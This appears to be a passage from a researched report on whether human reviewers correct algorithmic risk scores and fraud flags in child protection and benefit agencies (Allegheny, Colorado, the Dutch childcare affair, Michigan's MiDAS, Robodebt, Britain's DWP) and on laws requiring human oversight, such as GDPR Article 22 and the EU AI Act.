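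The trial offers some indirect evidence about Allegheny's default. Among children who scored 20 but whose cases the team closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team hadn't seen the score, but only 0.1 above when it had. Requiring an investigation at 20 would therefore have caught many vulnerable children missed by teams without the score, but few missed by teams that had it. Showing the number in Colorado may have achieved most of what a default would have. Nobody has tested this in Allegheny, where the screen shows a label instead of a number for high-scoring families.

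### A household's highest score

In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues audited the Allegheny tool. Their ACLU paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, argues, citing Mulligan and Bamberger, that settings which look technical are policy decisions. It describes an invented family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18. The maltreatment report is about the five-year-old. The county could show the screener his score, all three scores or only the highest. Under the county's rules, the fifteen-year-old's score makes the family high risk.

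Using the highest child's score makes large families look riskier. About 15% of the children in the data used to set the scale scored 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a household with one child would have a 15% chance of reaching 18, and a household with three would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³). Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction.

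The audit found that the county's rules would label 33% of black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size doesn't fully explain the gap, because black households also scored higher than other households of the same size. The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, although screeners see one result per household.

Gerchick and colleagues also questioned some of the data behind the score. The version they studied considered whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, a history that a family can never change. When they retrained the model without the probation records, its accuracy in ranking children fell from 0.739 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of families with a probation history whom the tool labelled high risk fell by more than 10%.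 The county could therefore have left those records out with almost no loss of accuracy.

The ACLU team asked the county for comment twice and had received none by publication. In its 2024 research summary, the county answers critics more generally, saying that staff always keep their discretion, that racial gaps have narrowed, and that many of the concerns parents, lawyers and social workers raised in discussion groups "did not appear justified". The developers likewise compare the tool with the human decisions that preceded it. The county has a more specific defence of household scores, which the audit acknowledges. Its policy of assessing every child in the home is older than the tool.

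These replies don't settle the matter, because a tool can improve on what staff did before and still be harsher on some families than it needs to be. Evidence that racial gaps narrowed after 2016 doesn't show that the county needed the jail and probation records, or that it had to show screeners a household's highest score. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of the county's documents, also criticizes how such choices were made. It argues that the county had closed off real public participation by the time it bought the tool, although it held six community meetings about the project.

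### Forms that steer the casework

Scores also shape what happens after an agency takes on a family. At the Midwestern agency where Saxena and colleagues spent eight months, staff filled in several scoring tools, including 7ei, which rates how well the people around a child respond to trauma. Thirteen participants, 65% of those interviewed, said 7ei scores led to practical steps. Staff planned family activities, such as picnics or sports, and discussed with parents and foster carers how trauma affects a child.

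Another tool, CANS, assesses an individual child's needs and strengths. Saxena and colleagues found that it limited workers' use of their own expertise and could lead to unnecessary services for a child when help for the whole family might have worked better. Both tools are essentially scored forms, but CANS drew staff's attention away from the family, while the other tool prompted them to work with it. These are workers' accounts from one agency, so they can't show which tool left children better off.

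### Why overrides look better here than in court

The most convincing explanation is that the workers had useful information that the tool lacked. In Colorado, the agency deliberately limited the model to family history, and the team heard the new allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. An allegation can include strong evidence about whether a child needs a visit, such as a teacher's description of bruises. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had facts that their algorithm left out, but many of them gave weight to much less informative ones, such as a missing telephone number.

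Child protection teams also have a different task from bail judges in that city, who are allowed to consider only the risks that their algorithm predicts. A child protection team has to decide whether an investigation would help, but its algorithm predicts how likely the child is to enter foster care. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. State law also rules out an investigation if the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect, however high the score. A team may therefore close a high-scoring case even if it agrees with the prediction.

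Training probably matters less. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners had learned the job without a score, and wonder whether later recruits would catch as many errors. Colorado's teams practised on examples in which the score should not decide the case. But many judges had also worked without an algorithm, and the better ones did not differ in experience. Group discussion might help, although Grimon and Mills found no clear difference in harm between larger and smaller teams.

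Overriding the algorithm may also have been easier for Allegheny's screeners than for Polish counsellors. Allegheny's supervisors already reviewed screeners' recommendations before the tool was introduced, so asking for approval to close a high-risk case added little to the routine.

Some of the contrast comes from how researchers measured success. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted agreement with a corrected version of the same algorithm as success, and Cheng's team counted a smaller racial gap. Angelova and colleagues compared judges' decisions with the outcomes the algorithm was built to predict. When Stapleton and colleagues did something similar for child protection, workers were right for 50.4% of children and the tool for 48.4%. In the original data, the tool was ahead by 4.5 points, and the team now thinks neither result shows which is more accurate. The selective labels problem also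 arises here because removal usually follows an investigation, so the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it.

Hospital records avoid much of this difficulty, but the Colorado trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills estimated how children would have fared under such a rule, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. When they assumed realistic benefits from an investigation, they found that children would have fared slightly worse than with workers who could see the score, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

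## Why did staff checks not stop wrongful fraud findings in benefit agencies?

Child protection workers could correct a risk score because they had heard the allegation, which the tool did not take into account. Officials who check benefit claims often have no such extra information. During the 2010s, agencies in the Netherlands and Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and in many of those cases an official had examined the file. The rules mostly gave these officials little chance to correct the system, even if they distrusted it.

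### What the Dutch official was told

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount later. From 2013, the tax authorities, which run the scheme, used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, drawing on investigations by the Dutch data protection authority and parliament. Its designers built the model by comparing past applications that had turned out correct with those that had turned out incorrect. The model gave an application points for each of several dozen risk factors it met. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

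One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because a model that gives foreigners higher scores treats people differently by nationality, even if it treats all foreign nationalities the same.

The official who opened the file was not told why the score was high. She couldn't tell whether it came from something worth checking or from the applicant's nationality, so she could only search the file for mistakes. The tax authorities described the model as a search for inaccurate applications, not fraud. A flag could therefore correctly point to an error, such as a missing signature, and still lead to a false accusation, because the official could label a parent a fraudster however small the error was.

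The default also worked against the parents, because payments stopped as soon as the model selected an application, before anyone had found a mistake in it. Officials then asked the parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit, but parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. They had to rebut a suspicion that the official handling their case may not have understood either.

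### How a small error became a large debt

The tax authorities could reclaim everything they had paid a family if the childcare contract lacked a signature or the parents paid their own share of the costs late or only in part. Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €12,500 a year. The state reimbursed up to 96% of poor families' costs, so this family receives €12,000 and must pay the other €500 itself. If it pays only €400, it might owe about €100 under a proportionate rule, but it could owe €12,000 under the rule the tax authorities applied. A rich family, reimbursed at 33.3%, would owe about €4,160 for the same lapse.

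A second rule barred parents labelled as fraudsters from paying in instalments if they had to repay more than €3,000. The authorities assumed, without checking, that these parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. They used the threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. The rule involved no model, but it removed a step at which an official might have asked whether the parent had meant to cheat.

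The authorities also had to show that their new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. An official who cleared a family did not help meet that target.

### How much of the harm came from the model

The model influenced whose payments stopped and whose files officials opened, while the law and the way the authorities enforced it determined what happened next. Picking the same number of families at random would have spread investigations evenly across nationalities, but a family with an incomplete payment would still have owed the whole benefit. If the authorities had kept the model but reclaimed debts in proportion to the error, non-citizens would still have faced more suspensions and investigations, but most of their bills would have been small. The recovery rules therefore probably explain most of the size of the debts, and the model partly explains who had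 to pay them.

The model explains only part of the wrongful fraud findings because officials also selected people by hand. After an alert about suspected fraud by 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The harsher enforcement also began in 2011, two years before the model. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

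By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims of the childcare benefits affair, and the government had promised at least €30,000 to everyone wrongly accused. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) suggested that the affair may have made officials more careful about ethnicity, which could explain their results with civil servants. Student grants were also affected. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024), a system for detecting misuse of the grants was more likely to flag students from racialised groups and those in vocational education. NL Times reported in May 2026 that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

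### Fraud findings by questionnaire in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in a 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor turned into code.

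When an employer's wage report didn't match a claimant's record, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If she didn't, the rules treated her silence as proof that she had deliberately misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also wrote that she had not deliberately given false information. Intent separates fraud from a mistake, but MiDAS could not assess it. Unless she appealed within 30 days, the agency demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take it from her tax refund or her wages.

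The agency's own arithmetic caused many of the mismatches. If an employer reported a quarter's pay without a weekly breakdown, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks, according to a class certification ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would record earnings of $500 in every week, so she would appear to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of her claim.

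The questionnaire did little to help her clear this up. CSG, a consulting company, had advised the agency to make it obvious that the form was about fraud and that claimants had to answer it. The agency's new form left out the facts behind the allegation and didn't warn claimants that not answering would count as fraud.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, an examiner opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she says she didn't see. In May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She admitted in court that she had been deleting the agency's emails. Deleting them was careless, but it is poor evidence that she had lied in 2013, because someone who no longer claims benefits might well ignore emails about them.

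Staff could also make fraud findings, but they had to follow the same logic trees. When a questionnaire went unanswered, the examiner was supposed to find fraud, whatever she thought of the claimant. CSG had told the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered the consequences too harsh. But it had recommended that examiners review the system's recommendations, rather than full automation, and that they get a manager's approval before departing from one, much as Allegheny's screeners must when they close a high-risk case.

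### Error rates with and without staff

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
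|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Investigator, after a computer flag | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

People usually quote an error rate of 93% for MiDAS, as University of Michigan (2024) does in an explainer. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

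Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong as automated ones, but the investigators may not account for the whole difference. The agency didn't say how it decided which cases to send to them. If people who ignored the questionnaire mostly had their cases decided automatically, and people who answered it mostly reached an investigator, the two groups differed from the start.

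It is also not always clear which group a case belongs in. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in Cahoo's case. But the records show the word "batch", which marks an automatic step, beside each change of status. The changes occurred seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The 44% also leaves out any flags that investigators dismissed, because the review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty. If investigators dismissed 20,000 bad flags, they prevented about twice as many wrongful findings as they made, but if they dismissed only 500, their checks were almost no use. The 44% does mean that the agency later reversed almost half of the fraud findings that investigators had confirmed.

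The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 reviewed cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Reversals for other reasons made up about 13% of the cases. Most of these mistakes therefore came from staff following a bad rule, and more careful staff would have made them too.

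Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. An earlier telephone call might have prevented some of these findings, but a reviewer with as little time per person as the Polish counsellors would struggle to track down someone who had moved house.

According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they weren't owed but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so it presumably cleared some people who had worked while claiming. The 85% and 44% are error rates for accusations of fraud, and the error rates for findings of overpayment were probably much lower.

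### The lawsuits over MiDAS

In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that made the end of automatic fraud findings binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. The ban would have done little for the roughly 9,900 people or cases in the second row of the table, because an investigator had already been involved.

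Compensation took longer. A state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. In a separate class action from the pandemic, a judge was due to consider a proposed $55 million settlement in April 2025, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025).

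Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs did less well. Two contractors, CSG and the software company Fast Enterprises, argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because their cases had not been fully automated by MiDAS. Lawson rejected this in 2020 because staff had applied the same logic trees. But he later refused to let the case go ahead as a class action, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors. According to the judgment, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), the four remaining plaintiffs had lost no continuing payments and could have appealed before the state collected anything. The court held that no earlier case had made it clear to the supervisors that the forms were unconstitutional, and it did not decide whether they were. Claims against the two contractors were still pending.

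### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake as MiDAS over a longer period, from 2015 to 2019. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits appeared to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming.

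Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for records. The scheme removed most of that checking and left recipients to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government conceded in 2019 that it couldn't lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

The scheme used no machine learning and was easy to explain. Almost any official could have seen that dividing by 26 is wrong for a person with irregular work, so a check by someone with the authority to telephone the employer would probably have caught many of the errors. The Dutch reviewers, however, couldn't check the reason for a flag because nobody told them what it was.

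### Britain's assurance that staff decide

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people on low incomes. A spokesperson promised that decisions on the selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff", according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

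In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals were upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups. The DWP replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The word "directly" matters because a model that selects claims for review can still determine whom staff examine.

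The assurance is probably true, but Dutch officials also decided whether to label a parent a fraudster. It would be more reassuring to know whether reviewers see the reason for a flag, how long they have for each case and whether payments continue during the review. The DWP says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but it doesn't require keeping them from reviewers.

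The DWP has more experience with another model, which has flagged requests for advances since May 2022. Advances are payments for new claimants who can't wait for their first Universal Credit payment. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, which saved less than £5 million. The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, says the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. If the other years were similar, staff rejected about one flagged request for every 600 advances paid. To judge how well staff check the flags, one would also need to know how many flagged requests they approved and how long those claimants waited for their money.

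The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* says the DWP published detailed fairness results for the first time in July 2025. IBTimes UK reported that, according to a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab, the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. In deciding whether to keep the advances model, the DWP weighs the statistical results against the scale of the fraud, the safeguards and the delay to payments. This is reasonable, but it means a disparity alone doesn't lead the department to drop the model.

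The same research group found that only 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error. If the new model raises that share, it could spare many claimants a review that finds nothing wrong. The DWP says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion.

Another British agency repeated the Dutch mistake of stopping payments first. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, citing The Guardian, reports that the tax authority suspended child benefit for 23,794 parents in an anti-fraud drive. At least 17,048 of them were entitled to it, just over 1,100 were not, and over 5,500 cases were unresolved. About 94% of the suspensions in resolved cases were therefore wrong. One parent lost the benefit after missing a flight because their child had a seizure at check-in.

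Michigan has started using AI to check food assistance before paying it. An official told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). A new federal law makes states with error rates above 6% pay part of the cost of benefits, and Michigan's rate was nearly 10%. The ACLU of Michigan has asked for evidence that the tool works and worries that the state has a financial incentive to wrongly deny people benefits. The Dutch tax authorities had a similar incentive.

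### Errors in files nobody opens

Reviewers can correct only the files that reach them, even if they have plenty of time and a full explanation of every flag. Suppose an agency has two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 5% of the claims in each group contain an error. A model flags 2,000 people in the first group and 500 in the second, and it is no better than chance at finding errors. Staff review every flagged file without mistakes and find 100 errors in the first group and 25 in the second, but they miss the other 875 because those files were never flagged.

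The agency's records now contain four times as many errors for the first group, although the groups are equally accurate. If the agency trains its next model on these records and counts unopened files as correct, the model will rate the first group as four times as risky. Staff will then open even more of that group's files and find more errors there, even if nobody in the office is prejudiced or careless.

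This is the selective labels problem that makes bail decisions hard to judge, but a benefit agency can partly solve it by checking a random sample of unflagged files. In the example, checking 500 from each group would find about 25 errors in each and show that the groups are alike. The DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in requests for advances and infers it from wider statistics, according to a summary of its letter to MPs by Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that covers Parliament.

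Random checks also burden people who have made no mistake, who make up 950 of the 1,000 people in the example. That may be acceptable if their payments continue during the inquiry and small errors lead only to small corrections. Under the Dutch rules, random checks would have meant suspending benefits for all 1,000 families.

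## Does a legal duty of human oversight protect the people affected?

Many governments have laws, like Michigan's ban on fraud findings made by computer alone, that let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person reviews its output or can change it. The evidence suggests that this protects people when the reviewer has information the software lacks and the time and authority to act on it. The laws generally require a reviewer but leave much of the decision about the reviewer's information, time and authority to the agency.

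### What happened after the railway couplers

Jones warned that lawmakers often do harm by simply adding a person to an automated process or removing one. The idea came from "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In Bainbridge's account, an engineer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything she can. The operator is left to do the tasks that were too hard to automate and to watch the machine in case it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't practise, so the operator is least prepared when he has to step in. A better machine makes this worse, because it fails less often and its operator therefore needs more training.

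Jones thinks lawmakers make a similar mistake, and her oldest example is the American railway. Before the 1890s, a worker joined two freight cars by standing between them as they rolled together, guiding a metal link into place and pulling his hand away before the buffers met. In 1893 Congress required couplers that locked automatically. Jones reports that one railway employee in 428 was killed in 1894 and one in 33 injured. After the companies had complied, the figures were one in 357 and one in 19, an increase of a fifth in the death rate and almost three quarters in the injury rate. Jones concludes that more workers died because Congress ignored how they interacted with the equipment.

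But those figures cover all accidents, and coupling became safer. In *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, the economic historian Mark Aldrich gives death rates by cause for trainmen, who did the coupling. The third row below is calculated from the others.

| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coupling cars | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Falling from cars or hitting overhead obstructions | 2.44 | 2.03 |
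| Everything else | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| **All causes** | **6.45** | **7.35** |

The 1893 law also required better brakes, so fewer men had to ride on top of the cars to work the brakes by hand. Both dangers the law targeted therefore declined, while deaths from other causes rose by about 60%. Coupling also fell from 36% of non-fatal injuries to American railway employees in 1893 to under 5% in 1907, according to the International Labour Office's *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*.

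Jones's starting year also affects the comparison. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history written for the US railway regulator, gives figures for 1893, when one worker in 320 was killed and one in 28 injured. Measured from that year, the death rate fell by about 10%, but the injury rate still rose by almost half. The railways employed 11% fewer trainmen in 1894 than in 1893, and work was probably safer in a slack year.

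Some of the increase in recorded injuries may reflect better reporting, since a 1901 law required railways to report accidents every month. A company can overlook a crushed finger more easily than a death, so better reporting would have raised recorded injuries more than recorded deaths, and recorded injuries did rise more. Traffic was also getting faster and denser, and many crews worked dangerously long hours.

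Jones could still be partly right. The International Labour Office observed that only automatic couplers were strong enough for longer and heavier trains. If the new couplers allowed companies to run such trains, and the trains killed men in other ways, the law contributed indirectly to the rise. The accident totals can't show whether this happened. They are fairly good evidence that the law reduced the dangers it addressed, and weak evidence that it backfired.

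Railway deaths fell steadily after 1910. Aldrich gives much of the credit to laws that made accidents expensive for employers. After a federal law of 1908, a death that had once cost a railway perhaps $200 cost about $2,000, and large companies suddenly became interested in safety. The liability law gave the people who ran the whole system a reason to look for dangers beyond the one task that the couplers had changed.

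Jones's other four cases are more recent. American courts have tended to hold that no search takes place until a human sees the information, which she thinks encouraged agencies to collect data in bulk by machine. Red-light cameras led fewer drivers to run red lights, but at many junctions drivers braked differently and caused more rear-end collisions. Telemarketing rules are stricter for calls by machines than for calls by people, although both annoy people because they are unwanted. Of the five cases, only the remaining one directly concerns human oversight. Since 1995, European law has given people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by computer. Jones argues that this right has done little to prevent errors by either humans or machines, but she doesn't count the errors.

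### What the law asks of a reviewer

That European right is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. One exception allows decisions that a country's law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a tax office may still settle returns by computer.

An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this "quasi-automation" and argues that it lets organisations escape rules written for fully automated decisions. One of his examples is border control, where an EU guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That is hardly enough time to assess what an algorithm has inferred from the traveller's booking and social media.

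European regulators have tried to close this loophole. Their guidance, quoted in *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Strange Loops* adds that a false appearance of human judgment is itself harmful, because it can deprive people of a real chance to contest a decision. A claimant who believes a caseworker judged her character might write a letter defending her honesty, when the actual problem is that the software averaged her wages.

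The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, each company could say the other was responsible, and people in the woman's position would lose the protection of Article 22.

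The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that almost always follows its risk score. But whether Article 22 applies would then depend on how much staff rely on the score, even if they follow it because it is nearly always right. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 would also have a reason to encourage some overrides, whether or not they improve its decisions.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

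None of this applies yet. The rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already in use by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly. The original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for older systems built for public authorities. An agency that buys a tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years before Article 14 applies to it. The amendment also weakened employers' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the people who oversee high-risk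 systems must still be competent.

Britain has moved away from the GDPR's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. Much of the protection therefore comes after the decision and depends on the person asking for it.

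In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards such as testing before use, training for operators, suitable human oversight and a route to human review or appeal. They were supposed to stop using systems that didn't comply, although officials could grant waivers. Canada's directive on automated decisions, in the 2021 text that Green surveyed, requires a human to make the final decision in federal cases likely to have a high or very high impact.

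American states have added their own rules. Washington requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that involve facial recognition. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana that include inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. Spatola, a social psychologist, worries that such rules cover whether a person can technically intervene but not whether that person is in a position to notice a mistake.

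That criticism applies to most of the national and European rules too. They increasingly mention competence and authority, which is better than only requiring a human to be involved. But none of them sets a minimum time for each case or the share of the system's errors that a reviewer should be able to catch. The Polish counsellors might have satisfied several of these rules because they had the legal power to change the category, even though their interviews lasted five minutes.

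### Green's two objections

The most thorough critique of these rules is by Green, who collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. These were laws, bills, official guidance and documents about American risk assessments. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight.

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions has no effect on courts or child protection agencies, where a person already makes the decision. Discretion doesn't help if officials use it badly, and he cites evidence that people often reject good advice and accept bad advice. He also criticizes the policies' usual criteria for "meaningful" oversight, which are that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and avoid depending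 on it. Judges can already disagree with the system, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system, so Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of this bias may not achieve much.

Green adds a version of Bainbridge's irony. Agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

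This part of the critique is somewhat too pessimistic. Green says the vast majority of research shows that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, but much of that research used laypeople or tasks in which participants had no information that the algorithm lacked. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's call screeners caught many wrong scores. The Colorado trial, which came later, also suggests that child protection workers add something. The irony applies most strongly when the official and the software use the same data.

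His second objection is that a duty of oversight makes bad tools look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Even an excellent reviewer isn't enough to protect the people affected by a tool that bad. Suppose the software produces 100 matches and four are right. A reviewer who keeps all four and rejects 90% of the 96 wrong ones will still approve about ten wrong matches, so roughly 70% of the people she passes on to detectives will be innocent. The decision to give officers this software contributed more to that result than anything she did.

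Green finds a related problem in a 2016 ruling of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The ruling can be partly defended, because appeal courts often ask whether a disputed piece of evidence affected the result, and finding that it made no difference in one case doesn't rule out its making a difference in others. But the ruling gives judges little guidance on how much weight to give a score.

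It is harder to show that oversight duties cause agencies to adopt bad tools. Agencies do use these duties as a defence. Austria's employment service, for example, described its algorithm as only a "second opinion", but the data protection authority still halted the system. Nobody knows how many of the tools in Green's survey the agencies would have dropped if they had been unable to promise human review.

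Green points out that the objection holds even if reviewers get better at their work. If a tool is unjust even when accurate, as critics say some police surveillance is, staff who correct its errors only make it more effective.

### Asking for evidence first

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it, which he calls institutional oversight. He doesn't want agencies to remove the human.

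In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision follows a fixed rule and the algorithm is reliable, the decision can be mostly automated, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

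The agency would also have to test how people and the software perform together, first in laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it. It would need a plan for monitoring the officials and the software afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and could refuse permission. Green's model for a city is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

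The demand for testing is the strongest part of the proposal. None of the policies that Green reviewed required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment, although most relied on people to make the algorithms safe. The experiments with laypeople seem less useful, because officials have behaved quite differently from laypeople in several studies. A small agency might also struggle to run a trial large enough to be informative. In Dane County, about 1,900 cases were too few to rule out a modest effect. Agencies that use the same software could share a trial, but the results might not carry over unless their screens and procedures were also similar.

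### Can a reviewer see discrimination?

Lawmakers often justify human oversight as a protection against discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that discriminated, and others with advice from one designed to be fair.

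The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a system.

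This counts against Article 14, because these people knew the kind of work involved and the Act's high-risk list includes both hiring and credit. But they were not officials, and a public agency may have stronger duties of equal treatment and staff who take those duties more seriously. The Dutch civil servants who evaluated teachers showed no sign of favouring advice that matched ethnic stereotypes.

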